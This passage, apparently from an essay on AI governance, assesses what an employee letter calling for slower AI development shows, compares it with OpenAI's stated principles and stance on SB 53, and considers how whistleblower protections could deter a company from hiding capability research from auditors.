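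The letter is good evidence that worry about speed is common among people who see unreleased models and know how their companies work. It can't show how common, because the signatories chose themselves and colleagues who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. It also gives no probability, so it can't help readers decide between 10 and 75 per cent.

Employees' signatures are even weaker evidence of how their employers would respond to a law. An employee risked little by signing, while a binding limit could cost a company billions. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that decisions about the pace of AI belong to democratic processes, not to any one company. But a company can hold that view and still lobby for a weak limit. OpenAI's changing position on SB 53 is a better guide to how it would respond than its statements of principle.

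The signatories could matter more once a law exists. A developer that wanted to disguise capability research would need many engineers to keep quiet about it. If hundreds of them had publicly asked for pacing, managers would have more reason to fear that someone would tell the auditor, provided the law protected whistleblowers.
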